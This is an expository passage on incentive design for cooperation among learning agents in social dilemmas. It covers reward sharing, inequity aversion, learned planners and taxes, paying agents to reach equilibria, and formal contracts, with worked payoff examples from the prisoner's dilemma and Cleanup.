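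To make cooperation the better choice in a single round, the designer has to change the game that the agent is learning. The simplest way is to train the agent on a mixture of its own reward and its partner's:

(1 − w) × own reward + w × partner's reward

With the standard payoffs, an agent that switches from cooperating to defecting gains 1 and costs its partner 3, so its mixed reward changes by

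(1 − w) − 3w = 1 − 4w

At a weight of 1/4, the agent no longer gains by defecting, and above 1/4 it does better to cooperate whatever its partner does.

| Weight on partner's reward | Both cooperate | Defect on a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1 |

Putting a weight of w on the partner's reward changes the slope of a policy-gradient learner's reward from −1 to 4w − 1, as a fine of 4w would. Nobody has to decide what counts as defection, because the partner's loss enters the agent's reward directly, but the agent does need to know its partner's reward.

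The mixture also does not deter harmless competition. When two agents reach for the same apple, an agent with a weight below 1/2 still gets more reward by taking it, whereas Tang and colleagues' detector would classify the attempt as defection.

### How much sharing is enough

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) studied agents that actually hand over part of their reward. Each agent keeps a fraction s and divides the rest equally among the others. They define a game's self-interest level as the largest s at which cooperation is still the better choice, whatever the others do. It is 3/4 in the standard prisoner's dilemma, which matches the weight of 1/4 above. In both Chicken and Stag Hunt it is 2/3.

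Agents in larger groups often have to share much more of their reward. In the four-agent public goods game where each unit invested returns 0.3 to everyone, an investor loses 0.7 and the other three gain 0.9 between them. If each agent splits the reward it gives away equally among the other three, investing benefits the investor only when every agent keeps less than 30 per cent of its own reward. At 25 per cent, each agent receives a quarter of the group's total reward, so all four would be maximising that total.

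The amount of reward agents need to share can be much smaller if each agent depends on only a few others. Willis and colleagues compared two ways of extending the prisoner's dilemma to larger groups. In both, a defector gains 1 and a cooperator provides others with 3. In one version everyone else splits the 3 equally, and in the other it all goes to one neighbour in a ring. The table gives the most that an agent can keep when it can choose whom to share with.

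| Agents | Benefit spread over everyone else | Benefit goes to one neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 60% | 75% |
| 10 | 25% | 75% |
| 100 | 3% | 75% |

In the ring, each agent needs to share only with the neighbour whose cooperation it benefits from. If each agent had to share equally with everyone, the ring would be as demanding as the other version.

These calculations require a table of payoffs, which a world like Cleanup doesn't have. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the level by training agents instead.

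1. Train one selfish agent alone, then add more until the world has its full number.
2. Continue training while reducing, in stages, the share of reward that each agent keeps.
3. Find the largest share at which the group's total is not significantly below the best total measured.

Starting with selfish policies makes the test harder. If agents still learn to cooperate from there, they probably would from other starting points too.

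In Commons Harvest, a game related to Harvest, groups of two to four selfish agents kept the apples growing, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches. Each agent in a larger group bears less of the loss from overharvesting because more agents share it.

In one of the worlds with seven agents, the group's total reward averaged 208 when each agent kept 46 per cent of its own reward, 295 at 33 per cent and 540 at 29 per cent. Sharing more than that brought no improvement. By this measure, each agent had to give away about 71 per cent of its reward to the other six, so it still weighed its own reward two and a half times as heavily as any other agent's. The estimate rests on five training runs per setting, and totals varied widely between runs when agents kept 46 or 33 per cent.

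### Learning how much to share

The designer may not know the right shares in advance. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *D3C*, let agents find them during training.

1. Each agent starts by keeping 99 per cent of its reward.
2. It makes a small random change to how it divides its reward among the group, and keeps to the new division for a random number of training steps.
3. If its return falls during the trial, it moves the division in the opposite direction. Otherwise it leaves the division as it was.

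The rule resembles Pavlov, the win-stay, lose-shift strategy, except that the agent adjusts its incentives instead of its moves. The agents only redistribute the game's reward, so the group's total does not change.

Gemp and colleagues first tested the method on a model road network. When a shortcut opened, selfish drivers all took it, and their journeys lengthened from 65 minutes to 80. Drivers using D3C did nearly as well as they would have under the best possible arrangement. In the Coin Game, D3C agents earned nearly as much in total as fully cooperative agents, though in some runs they defected for a while before cooperating again.

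In Cleanup, D3C raised both the group's total reward and individual rewards above those of plain learners. Agents trained directly on the group's total always split into three that ate apples and two that cleaned for no reward of their own. The D3C agents took turns, and all earned some reward.

Willis and colleagues object that D3C trades off the group's reward against the amount of sharing, so it may not reach the best outcome. The experiments support this, since D3C agents earned somewhat less than fully cooperative ones. D3C also did worse than plain learning in one of Tang and colleagues' tests.

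### Inequity aversion in the prisoner's dilemma

A designer can also penalise inequality. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for this in 1999 to explain how people behave in experiments, and Hughes and colleagues adapted it for learning agents. In a group of N agents, agent i trains on

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here r is the reward from the game, and each sum runs over the other agents j. The first sum adds up how far agent i is behind others, and α sets the size of the penalty for being behind. The second adds up how far agent i is ahead of others, and β sets the size of the penalty for being ahead.

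With the standard payoffs, a defector finishes 4 ahead of a cooperator. The agent choosing the row therefore trains on these rewards:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | −4α |
| Defect | 4 − 4β | 1 |

If β is above 1/4, an agent does better to cooperate with a cooperator, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. But mutual defection remains one too, because two defectors earn the same and so incur no penalty, while an agent that cooperated alone would get −4α instead of 1. Inequity aversion turns the prisoner's dilemma into a kind of Stag Hunt.

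Where learners end up then depends on where they start. With β at 1/2 and α at zero, greed is −1 and fear is 1, the same as in Stag Hunt, so an agent learns to cooperate only if its partner cooperates more than half the time. If α is also 1/2, fear rises to 3 and the threshold to 75 per cent. In this game, a dislike of being behind only makes cooperation harder. It becomes useful when the agent that is behind can respond, for example by imposing a fine.

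### Inequity aversion in Cleanup and Harvest

In a game with many steps, agents collect rewards at different times, so comparing them one step at a time would be misleading. Hughes and colleagues had agents compare running totals that fade:

new total = fading factor × old total + latest reward

Every agent could see every other agent's running total. The best results came with α at 5 and β at 0.05. A β this small can still matter because leads accumulate. If the fading factor were 0.95, an agent that earned 1 more per step than everyone else would build up a lead of 20. It would then lose 0.05 × 20 = 1 per step, which would cancel its whole advantage.

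Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five policy-gradient learners with either kind of aversion in Cleanup and Harvest. All agents had the fining beam, which takes 50 reward from its target and 1 from the agent firing it.

| Agents dislike | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Being ahead | Large improvement, if most of the group has the aversion | Small improvement when all five have it |
| Being behind | No improvement | Large improvement, even when only one has it |

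In Cleanup, an agent that dislikes being ahead can directly reduce its penalty by cleaning the water, which grows apples for the agents that are behind. When all five agents in a group had this aversion, two of them settled into doing large amounts of cleaning, and the group earned a high total without relying on fines. In Harvest, the same agents would have to hold back from picking apples. How much that helps the others depends on where the apples are, so the penalty gives a less reliable signal.

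Agents that dislike being behind influenced others by fining them. With α at 5 and four other agents, each unit by which another agent is ahead lowers the agent's reward by 1.25. If one agent is 10 ahead, fining it removes a loss of 12.5. The punisher loses 1 by issuing the fine, and at most 3.75 more by falling further behind the other three. It therefore gains by punishing even if the target never changes its behaviour, which avoids second-order free riding.

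In Harvest, one such agent in a group of five was enough to stop the others from stripping the patches. Fines for overharvesting reached an agent while it was still picking, so it could learn what it had done wrong. But the group lost so much reward to fines that its total reward rose by much less than the number of apples it ate. In Cleanup, fines did not help, because they made free riding less rewarding without making cleaning more attractive.

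Hughes and colleagues then delayed the inequity terms, so that a lead affected an agent's reward only some time after the agent gained it. The benefits disappeared in both games. This suggests that inequity aversion works largely by giving agents an early signal of harm that would otherwise show up much later.

The formula responds to inequality whether or not defection caused it. In another test, two agents were in separate rooms, and one began with twice as many apples through no action of its own. The other could press a button that removed the richer agent's uncollected apples, though this brought it no reward. Agents with a built-in penalty for being behind pressed the button. In a larger game, they would presumably also fine a cooperator that had been lucky or efficient.

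### Other shaping terms and recent variants

Other added rewards have also led agents to cooperate in Cleanup. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* lists several, including one that encourages agents to keep a set ratio between their own average reward and everyone else's, and one that rewards them for influencing what others do next.

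Work from 2026 has tried to combine these preferences and to reduce the information agents need. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines concern for others' rewards with concern for equality, and applies both to long-run returns instead of the reward at each step, so the comparison includes delayed consequences. The experiments use Harvest and Cleanup, including a harder version of Cleanup in which attempts to clean fail half the time.

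Both weighting and inequity aversion assume that an agent can see what others earn. Mohamed and colleagues designed social preferences for agents that can't. They tested them in Cleanup, Commons Harvest and Escape Room, a game where pulling a lever rewards only another agent, so selfish learners earn nothing.

They compare these agents with others that see the true rewards. They also include a control that rescales an agent's own reward without using any information about other agents. Rescaling alone can change how well an agent learns, and without the control a researcher could mistake that change for a benefit of caring about the group.

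### Exploitation by unshaped agents

The main objection to shaping is that selfish agents can exploit shaped ones. An agent that gives its partner's reward a weight above 1/4 cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma whatever its partner does. A selfish partner learns to defect and earns 4 a round, while the shaped agent cooperates as its designer intended and earns 0 for its owner.

Suppose two owners each decide whether to shape their agent in this way. A shaped agent cooperates and an unshaped one defects, so the owners now face the original prisoner's dilemma in place of their agents. Willis and colleagues similarly argue that self-interested, independent agents may have no reason to adopt rewards beyond those of the game.

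Inequity aversion offers some protection against exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma, because an inequity-averse agent does better to defect against a constant defector. It offers less in Cleanup, where Hughes and colleagues describe their agents that dislike being ahead as "quite exploitable", since cooperation required nearly the whole group to have the aversion. An agent that is behind free-riders receives no penalty for being ahead, so that penalty gives it no way to respond to them.

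Language-model agents can be exploited in the same way. In *OpenSocialJax*, some agents received instructions to care about the whole group and others to eat as many apples as possible. In the variant of Cleanup, a selfish agent among four group-minded ones earned more than it would have if all five had been group-minded. A single group-minded agent among selfish ones still earned more than an agent in an entirely selfish group, because apples grow only if someone cleans.

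One reply is to make the shaping conditional, so that an agent cares about others only to the extent that they cooperate, much as tit-for-tat bases its moves on the other player's. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* cites work by Eccles and colleagues (2019) in which agents received a reward for matching how "nice" the others had been, and this too brought cooperation in Cleanup. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) uses a bonus that depends on public signals and on whether the agent itself has cooperated. In a simulated market, agents with the bonus found the best equilibrium for the group more often than agents without it. Such conditions bring back the problem of detecting defection, which simple weighting avoids.

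Handing over real reward can also make sharing worthwhile for a selfish owner, because it changes the partner's incentives as well. Suppose one agent gives its partner slightly more than a third of whatever it earns and gets nothing in return. When the partner cooperates, it gives up 1 but raises the sharer's reward by 3 and gets back more than 1 of that, so it cooperates. The sharer still does better to defect, so it earns 4 and keeps about 2.67, while the partner gets about 1.33. Both get more than the 1 they would each get from mutual defection, but their total of 4 is less than the 6 they would get from mutual cooperation.

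For both to cooperate, both must share, and each needs assurance, such as a binding contract, that the other will keep to the arrangement. An owner may also refuse to take part. Willis and colleagues give the example of Chicken, where a player who expects its opponent to cooperate anyway can get 4 by defecting but only 3 under the sharing agreement.

The objection has less force when one designer controls every agent, as a company does with robots in its own warehouse. The designer cares about the group's total reward, so it has no reason to leave some agents selfish and could even train all of them on that total. But in a large group, each agent then has trouble telling whether its own actions raised the total, and some agents learn to do very little. Partial sharing ties each agent's reward more closely to its own actions, so it may be easier to learn from even when all the agents have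 the same goal.

That protection ends when the agents meet others from outside their group. Two delivery companies could each train their own robots to give way to one another, but if the two fleets share a pavement, each company would gain by making its robots give way slightly less often to the other's.

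## A planner that learns which rewards and fines to set

A city can pay or charge the owners of delivery robots for what the robots do on its pavements, even though it can't retrain the robots itself. In research on learning agents, this role belongs to a planner, an outside agent that gives extra rewards and fines to raise social welfare. The planner usually has to learn which ones to set because it doesn't know in advance how the agents will respond.

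### What rewards and fines cost

With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, an agent gains 1 by defecting, so a reward of just over 1 for cooperating works as well as a fine of just over 1 for defecting. But the planner gives the reward every time an agent cooperates and imposes the fine only when one defects. The table shows the total rewards and fines per round for two agents, with both amounts rounded to 1.

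| Chance that each agent cooperates | Rewards paid | Fines imposed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 2 | 0 |

Rewards cost the planner less than fines while most agents defect, but fines cost less once most cooperate. To sustain full cooperation with rewards, the planner has to pay 2 a round indefinitely. With a credible fine, it pays only to monitor for defection.

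### Promising payments without the power to fine

Many outside parties can't fine anyone. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004) studied one that can't change the rules, forbid an action or collect money. It can only promise payments that depend on what everyone does, and the agents trust it to pay. The only assumption about how agents choose is that none picks an action if another is never worse for that agent and sometimes better.

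They proved that the lowest price of bringing about a particular outcome is

price = sum over all agents of (the most the agent could get by changing only its own action − what it gets in the outcome)

For mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, this is 4 − 3 = 1 for each agent, or 2 a round in total. The planner can avoid paying anything exactly when the outcome is already an equilibrium, because it can then promise rewards only for outcomes that won't happen. In Stag Hunt, for example, it can promise each agent 1.1 for cooperating when its partner defects. Cooperating is then better for each agent whatever the other does, so both cooperate and the planner never pays.

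In Chicken, mutual cooperation also costs the planner 2 a round, and it gives a social welfare of 6. The planner could have one agent cooperate and the other defect without paying anything, since that is already an equilibrium, and social welfare would be 5. The planner therefore pays 2 for mutual cooperation to raise social welfare by 1.

These amounts assume the planner knows every payoff and the agents understand its promises. An independent learner discovers a promised reward only by receiving it, so even in Stag Hunt the planner would have to give the reward a few times while the agents were learning.

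### Looking ahead to the agents' next update

Baumann and colleagues built a planner that learns which rewards and fines to give two policy-gradient learners. After observing their actions, it can add up to 3 to each learner's reward or subtract up to 3. It is trained to maximise social welfare, counting only the rewards from the game itself.

A planner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with social welfare as its reward, gets no direct signal about its choices. It hands out rewards and fines after the agents have acted, so its choice cannot change that round's welfare. The choice affects welfare only later, after the agents have learned from it.

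Baumann and colleagues therefore borrowed the look-ahead from LOLA, the opponent-shaping method. Their planner calculates what welfare will be after the agents' next update.

1. It predicts how each agent will change its policy parameter θᵢ. The change is the agent's step size ηᵢ multiplied by the slope of its total reward, including the planner's rewards and fines.
2. It estimates the resulting welfare as V + Σ (change in θᵢ × slope of V with respect to θᵢ), where V is current welfare.
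3. It adjusts its own parameters to increase that estimate.

The planner's parameters don't affect V directly, so its gradient contains only the effects that pass through the agents' learning:

Σ ηᵢ × (effect of the planner's parameters on the slope of agent i's reward) × (slope of V with respect to θᵢ)

Suppose the planner controls only r, the reward for cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, a higher r raises the slope of each agent's reward, as a higher fine would, and welfare rises with cooperation. Both effects are positive, so the planner keeps raising r. Once r exceeds 1, the agents start to cooperate more.

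The signal also depends on how undecided the agents are. In these experiments, an agent's probability of cooperating, x, is an S-shaped function of its parameter, so each of the two effects is multiplied by x(1 − x). Together, these factors multiply the signal by about 0.035 when x is 25 per cent and 0.0001 when x is 1 per cent. A planner introduced after the agents had settled on defection would therefore get a signal about 360 times weaker than one present from the start.

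The gradient above treats a reward for cooperating and a fine for defecting alike. To discourage large interventions, Baumann and colleagues subtract a small multiple of their size from the planner's objective, counting both rewards and fines. This term uses the average amount each agent receives or loses, so a reward and a fine that cancel out on average add nothing to it.

The method described so far requires access to the agents' parameters and gradients, which their owners may not want to reveal. Baumann and colleagues suggest estimating the agents' policies from their actions instead, but leave testing this to future work.

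### Cooperation with the planner on and off

Baumann and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, with both agents starting at a 25 per cent chance of cooperating. They trained the agents for 4,000 episodes with the planner on, then another 4,000 with it off. The table gives the average probability of mutual cooperation. Greed was 0.5 in their version of Chicken, half its value in the prisoner's dilemma.

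| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After switching it off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

The planner produced almost full cooperation in all three games. As expected from the payoffs, cooperation continued without the planner in Stag Hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Results in Chicken varied widely between runs, and some pairs were probably still moving towards the equilibrium in which one agent defects.

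In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner began by rewarding cooperation. Once the agents cooperated most of the time, it stopped rewarding mutual cooperation and relied on fines for defection. The cost comparison predicts this switch, and the planner learned it through the cost term. The agents defected less and less, so the amount the planner handed out or took away fell towards zero.

Two variants did worse. In one, the planner could only move reward from one agent to the other, so its budget always balanced. In the other, the planner had to estimate the values in its gradient from sampled play. The second number in each cell is the average size of the planner's interventions per round.

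| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 98.7%, 0.77 | 99.0%, 0.41 | 99.1%, 0.45 |
| Exact values, balanced budget | 91.4%, 0.61 | 98.9%, 0.31 | 69.2%, 0.19 |
| Estimated values | 61.3%, 3.31 | 52.2%, 2.65 | 96.0%, 4.89 |

A planner with a balanced budget can't reward both agents for cooperating or fine both for defecting. It can still move reward from a lone defector to its partner, and a transfer of just over 1 would make cooperation the better choice in all three games. The low average in Stag Hunt is therefore a failure of learning. The spread between runs is consistent with about seven of the ten runs reaching full cooperation and the other three reaching none.

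The drop with estimated values is more worrying, because a planner outside these small games would rarely know the exact values. In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner intervened more than four times as heavily with estimated values as with exact ones, and got much less cooperation.

The method also worked in a prisoner's dilemma with ten agents, but had only limited success in a game with many steps. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, tested it in the Coin Game on a three-by-three grid. The planner had the agents' exact value functions and trained for 250,000 episodes. In five runs, the agents left each other's coins alone somewhat more often than selfish learners would, but they never fully cooperated. In one run, an agent ended up scoring well below zero, the average it would have got if both agents had grabbed every coin. Baumann describes the training as brittle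 and suggests that the planner may have been rewarding or fining agents for picking up coins of any colour.

### Agents that learn to pay one another

The same look-ahead can work without a planner. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a method called Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), in which each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function. The incentive function is a neural network that sets how much the agent rewards each of the others for what they do. It can't impose fines.

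1. The agents play an episode, and each receives its own reward from the game plus whatever the others pay it.
2. Each agent updates its policy on that total.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase its own game reward in the new episode, minus a charge for what it paid out in the first. To do this, it traces how its payments changed the others' updates.

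LIO measures the effect of an update afterwards, whereas Baumann and colleagues' planner predicts it. Each LIO agent is trained to increase its own reward rather than social welfare.

Yang, Li and colleagues designed the game Escape Room to show why this look-ahead matters. In the two-agent version, an agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if the other agent pulls a lever and loses 1 for doing so. Ordinary learners never solved it. Learners that could give rewards as one of their normal actions sometimes solved it, but results varied widely between runs. An agent that rewards its partner gains nothing until the partner has learned to pull the lever, which takes many episodes. LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9, with one rewarding the other for pulling the lever, and they also came close to the best possible total with three agents. A version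 of LIO that estimated the other agents' policies from their behaviour succeeded too, though it learned more slowly.

In Cleanup with two agents, one LIO agent cleaned while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they earned almost as much as a single policy trained to control both. For much of training, the harvester gave larger rewards for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. Later it also rewarded misses, perhaps because the cleaner had stopped missing and the harvester had forgotten how to distinguish the two. With only two agents, the harvester could not leave the rewards to anyone else. In a larger group, each harvester would do better by leaving them to the others, which is second-order free riding again.

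Two LIO agents also learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But when Yang, Li and colleagues paired one with an ordinary learner, the LIO agent defected and paid its partner to cooperate. With the standard payoffs, a payment of just over 1 would be enough. The payer would keep almost 3, about as much as it would get from mutual cooperation. The partner would get just over 1, barely more than from mutual defection. Rewards can therefore produce a split as uneven as extortion does. Yang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could misuse its incentive function to exploit others, and that recipients in their experiments couldn't refuse a payment.

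### A central designer for larger worlds

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gave the incentive function to a central designer that maximises social welfare minus the incentives it gives out. Like LIO, MetaGrad measures the effect of its incentives after the agents have updated.

In a five-agent Escape Room where two agents had to pull the lever, the best possible score was about 26. The three that leave earn 30 in total, the two at the lever lose 2 in total, and the designer's rewards to those two subtract just over 2 more. MetaGrad reached about 26, and it also came close to the best score with ten agents. At first it rewarded agents that then left by the door, but it learned to stop. A designer trained by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in only one run out of eight, and that run used the random seed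 on which the designer had been tuned. In a two-agent Cleanup, MetaGrad rewarded one agent for cleaning while the other ate.

Yang, Wang and colleagues also tried Baumann and colleagues' rule in Escape Room, where it became numerically unstable. Baumann later had trouble with the Coin Game as well. Measuring the agents' updates therefore seems to work better than predicting them, though MetaGrad still needs either the agents' parameters and gradients or a good model of them.

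### Learned taxes

A planner can also set taxes. The best-known example is *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), in which agents with different skills gather materials, trade them and build houses for income. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket and shares the proceeds equally among the agents. The planner and the agents all learn by ordinary reinforcement learning.

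The planner and the agents disrupt each other's learning, so Zheng, Trott and colleagues trained them in stages. They gradually introduced a utility penalty for working, then taxes, and exposed the agents to highly random tax rates before the planner began to optimise. In a simulation with four agents, the learned taxes raised one measure of welfare by 8 per cent and the product of equality and productivity by 12 per cent, compared with taxes set by a well-known formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. These gains occurred even though the agents found ways to reduce their tax bills.

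Yang, Wang and colleagues used MetaGrad in the same kind of economy and got better results without the staging. Early in training, their planner raised its score quickly by taxing skilled agents until incomes were almost equal. Those agents then had little reason to work, and production collapsed before the planner changed its tax policy. Because the planner looked only one update ahead, it did not account for a response that took thousands of episodes to unfold.

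These experiments test whether a planner can learn, but they are weaker evidence about defection because the economy isn't known to be a social dilemma. The results also depend on how the designer defines welfare, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model set the taxes instead and revised them after each simulated tax year. Welfare was similar to what the Saez formula achieved.

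### Steering agents with unknown preferences

More recently, researchers have studied how little a planner needs to know and spend. They usually assume that the agents have no regret, meaning that over time no single fixed action would have earned an agent noticeably more on average than the actions it took. Many learning algorithms guarantee this, so the planner doesn't need to know which one an agent uses.

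*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) extends k-implementation to no-regret learners. The planner pays each agent a little for playing its part in a chosen equilibrium and compensates it if others don't play theirs. No fixed total budget is enough for an arbitrarily long game. But if each agent makes a single choice per round, the average payment over T rounds can shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4), so it halves each time the game becomes 16 times longer. This result covers mutual cooperation in Stag Hunt, but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium and the planner still has to pay 2 a round.

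That method requires the planner to know the agents' payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how the planner can discover them. Because a learner also responds to past payments, the planner can't reliably infer its payoffs by raising the payment for cooperating until it switches. Instead, the planner sets up a contest in which it adjusts payments to minimise the agent's total reward while the agent tries to maximise it. The contest balances when the payments exactly offset the agent's preferences. If an agent gains 1 by defecting, the average payment for cooperating settles at 1 more than the payment for defecting.

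Zhang, Chen and colleagues also let the planner keep paying indefinitely if the result is worth the cost. In the prisoner's dilemma, a planner that values a unit of welfare as much as a unit of its own money would pay 2 a round to raise welfare from 2 to 6, for a net value of 4.

In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) study a planner that sees only the outcome of each multi-step game. The planner learns the agents' preferences, computes the equilibrium that best serves its goal and steers the agents there. They guarantee that average payments shrink in proportion to T^(−1/8), apart from slowly growing factors, where T is the number of rounds, so halving the average payment takes about 256 times as many rounds. The proof assumes that agents learn separately under each of several labels the planner sends them, and resume where they left off when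 a label returns. An ordinary independent learner wouldn't necessarily do that.

Other methods gain speed or precision by assuming more about the game. *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026) describes a planner that adjusts incentives without the agents' private information, if the social cost has a single lowest point and curves upwards around it. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) covers games where the world changes linearly and costs are quadratic. Its planner makes small random changes to the incentives to learn what the agents want, and reduces these changes over time. The agents' behaviour converges to the social optimum, and the planner's average budget imbalance shrinks towards zero. Baumann and colleagues' planner did worse with a balanced budget, but balancing the budget need not be an obstacle when this much of the game's structure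 is known.

### When the cheapest scheme isn't the best for welfare

A planner that minimises its spending may not maximise social welfare. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, May 2026) compares the two goals in a population of N agents that copy whoever is doing better. A cooperator gives up c so that its partner gains b. An institution spends θ on each agent it rewards or fines. A reward adds aθ to a cooperator's payoff, and a fine takes âθ from a defector's, where a and â measure how efficient each is. Welfare is the agents' total payoff minus what the institution spends.

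Each reward therefore changes welfare directly by (a − 1)θ, and each fine by −(1 + â)θ. If both efficiencies are 1, a reward only moves money from the institution to an agent, while a fine lowers welfare by 2θ. Either may still be worthwhile if it increases cooperation.

The cheapest scheme is the smallest incentive that achieves a chosen level of cooperation. The scheme that maximises welfare can be larger or smaller, depending on a. If a is above 1, each unit spent on rewards adds more than a unit to welfare, so in the model larger rewards keep raising welfare even after they stop changing behaviour. If a is below 1, part of each reward is wasted, and the reward that maximises welfare can be too small to meet the cooperation target, or even zero.

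Nguyen and colleagues found that the best fine was often zero. It was typically positive only when the benefit of cooperation, b, was exceptionally large compared with its cost, c, as in their example with b = 5 and c = 0.2. They also worked out when a reward yields at least as much welfare as a fine that has the same effect on behaviour. With 100 agents, and rewards and fines that share the same efficiency, a, their formula implies that this happens whenever a is at least 0.087. A reward can therefore match the fine even when more than nine-tenths of the money spent on it is lost.

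This result is compatible with the earlier point that a credible fine costs nothing once everyone cooperates, because the model adds up welfare only while the population contains both cooperators and defectors. It leaves out the period of full cooperation, when rewards cost the most. The result is therefore better evidence about the transition to cooperation than about maintaining it. For the transition, it is consistent with Baumann and colleagues' planner, which also started with rewards.

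The total also grows the longer the population stays mixed, so it favours slow change. With 100 agents, a = 1 and agents that almost always copy the more successful strategy, a reward that exactly offsets the gain from defecting scores highest. Agents take longest to settle when cooperating and defecting have equal payoffs, and all of that time counts in the institution's favour. The formulas imply that a much larger reward would score about 40 per cent lower, although it would spread cooperation faster and the payment itself would waste nothing.

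The case against fines also depends on the collected money being destroyed. If the institution gave that money to other agents, each fine would directly reduce welfare by only the θ spent on imposing it.

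## Fines that agents agree to in advance

Agents can do without a planner if they all agree on fines before they play. Such an agreement is a contract, which transfers reward between agents depending on their actions. Suppose two agents facing the standard prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which an agent that defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 1.5. If only one defects, the defector gets 2.5 and the cooperator gets 1.5, as with the same fine earlier, so each agent does better to cooperate whatever the other does. Both also prefer to sign, because each gets 3 with the contract and 1 without it.

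Once both agents cooperate, neither is fined. If an external mechanism transfers the reward automatically, punishing also takes no effort from the agents, so there is no second-order free riding.

### Proposing, accepting and playing

Christoffersen and colleagues add a contracting stage to the start of a game.

1. One agent proposes a contract from a set of permitted ones. The contract specifies what each agent pays or receives for each combination of actions in each situation. The payments always sum to zero.
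2. Each of the other agents accepts or rejects it.
3. If all accept, they play the game with the contract's payments added to their rewards. If any agent rejects it, they play the original game.

Christoffersen and colleagues use subgame-perfect equilibrium to predict what selfish agents will do. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points the agents never reach.

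Subgame perfection is a stricter test than Nash equilibrium because it rules out threats that an agent would not carry out. Suppose the responder plans to reject every contract, so the proposer offers nothing and both defect. This is a Nash equilibrium, since neither agent gains by changing only its own plan. But if the proposer did offer the fine of 1.5, the responder would get 3 by accepting and 1 by rejecting, so it would accept. The equilibrium is therefore not subgame-perfect.

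### Why selfish agents choose an efficient contract

The main theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues is that every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises social welfare if the agents have full information and can propose any contract. It covers games with many steps as well as games with a single choice.

The proof uses the fact that payments only move reward between agents, so the proposer receives social welfare minus whatever the others receive. The others accept if they get at least what they would have had without a contract. The proposer keeps everything above that, so it does best when the total is as large as possible. It can hold everyone to the best plan by proposing a forcing contract, under which an agent that departs from the plan pays more than it could gain by departing. If a supposed equilibrium fell short of the maximum, the proposer could offer a better plan, give each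 of the others slightly more than before and still gain.

The same reasoning shows who benefits. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer can combine the fine of 1.5 with a flat fee of 1.9 that the responder pays whatever happens. The first number in each cell is the proposer's payoff.

| Outcome | Fine only | Fine and fee |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 4.9, 1.1 |
| Proposer defects alone | 2.5, 1.5 | 4.4, −0.4 |
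| Responder defects alone | 1.5, 2.5 | 3.4, 0.6 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2.9, −0.9 |

The fee doesn't depend on anyone's actions, so cooperating is still the better choice for both. The responder accepts because 1.1 is more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection.

With several responders, the argument also requires each to vote as if its vote decides the outcome. Otherwise, they may reject a good contract, because a responder that expects another to reject it loses nothing by doing the same.

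### What the contract has to observe

Without restrictions, the set of possible contracts is enormous. Five agents with eight actions each have 32,768 combinations of actions in every situation, and a contract could attach different payments to each one. Christoffersen and colleagues show that a much smaller set is enough if the contract can detect deviations from the best plan. Such a contract needs little more than a definition of deviation and a large enough fine.

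Detection has to show which agent deviated, not just that one did. Suppose four agents play a public goods game in which each unit invested returns 0.3 to everyone, and a contract can depend only on the total invested. An agent that withholds its unit gains 0.7 and lowers the total from 4 to 3. To deter all four agents, the contract would have to make each of them at least 0.7 worse off whenever the total is 3. This is impossible because the contract's payments sum to zero, so they can't make everyone worse off. A collective fine would work if it destroyed the reward instead of redistributing it, but a transfer between agents has to depend on who withheld.

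A later version of the work, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), relaxes the requirement of full information. It shows that a richer set of contracts leads to higher welfare even when agents observe only part of what is happening. The drawback is that learning agents then have more contracts to explore.

### Teaching agents to use contracts

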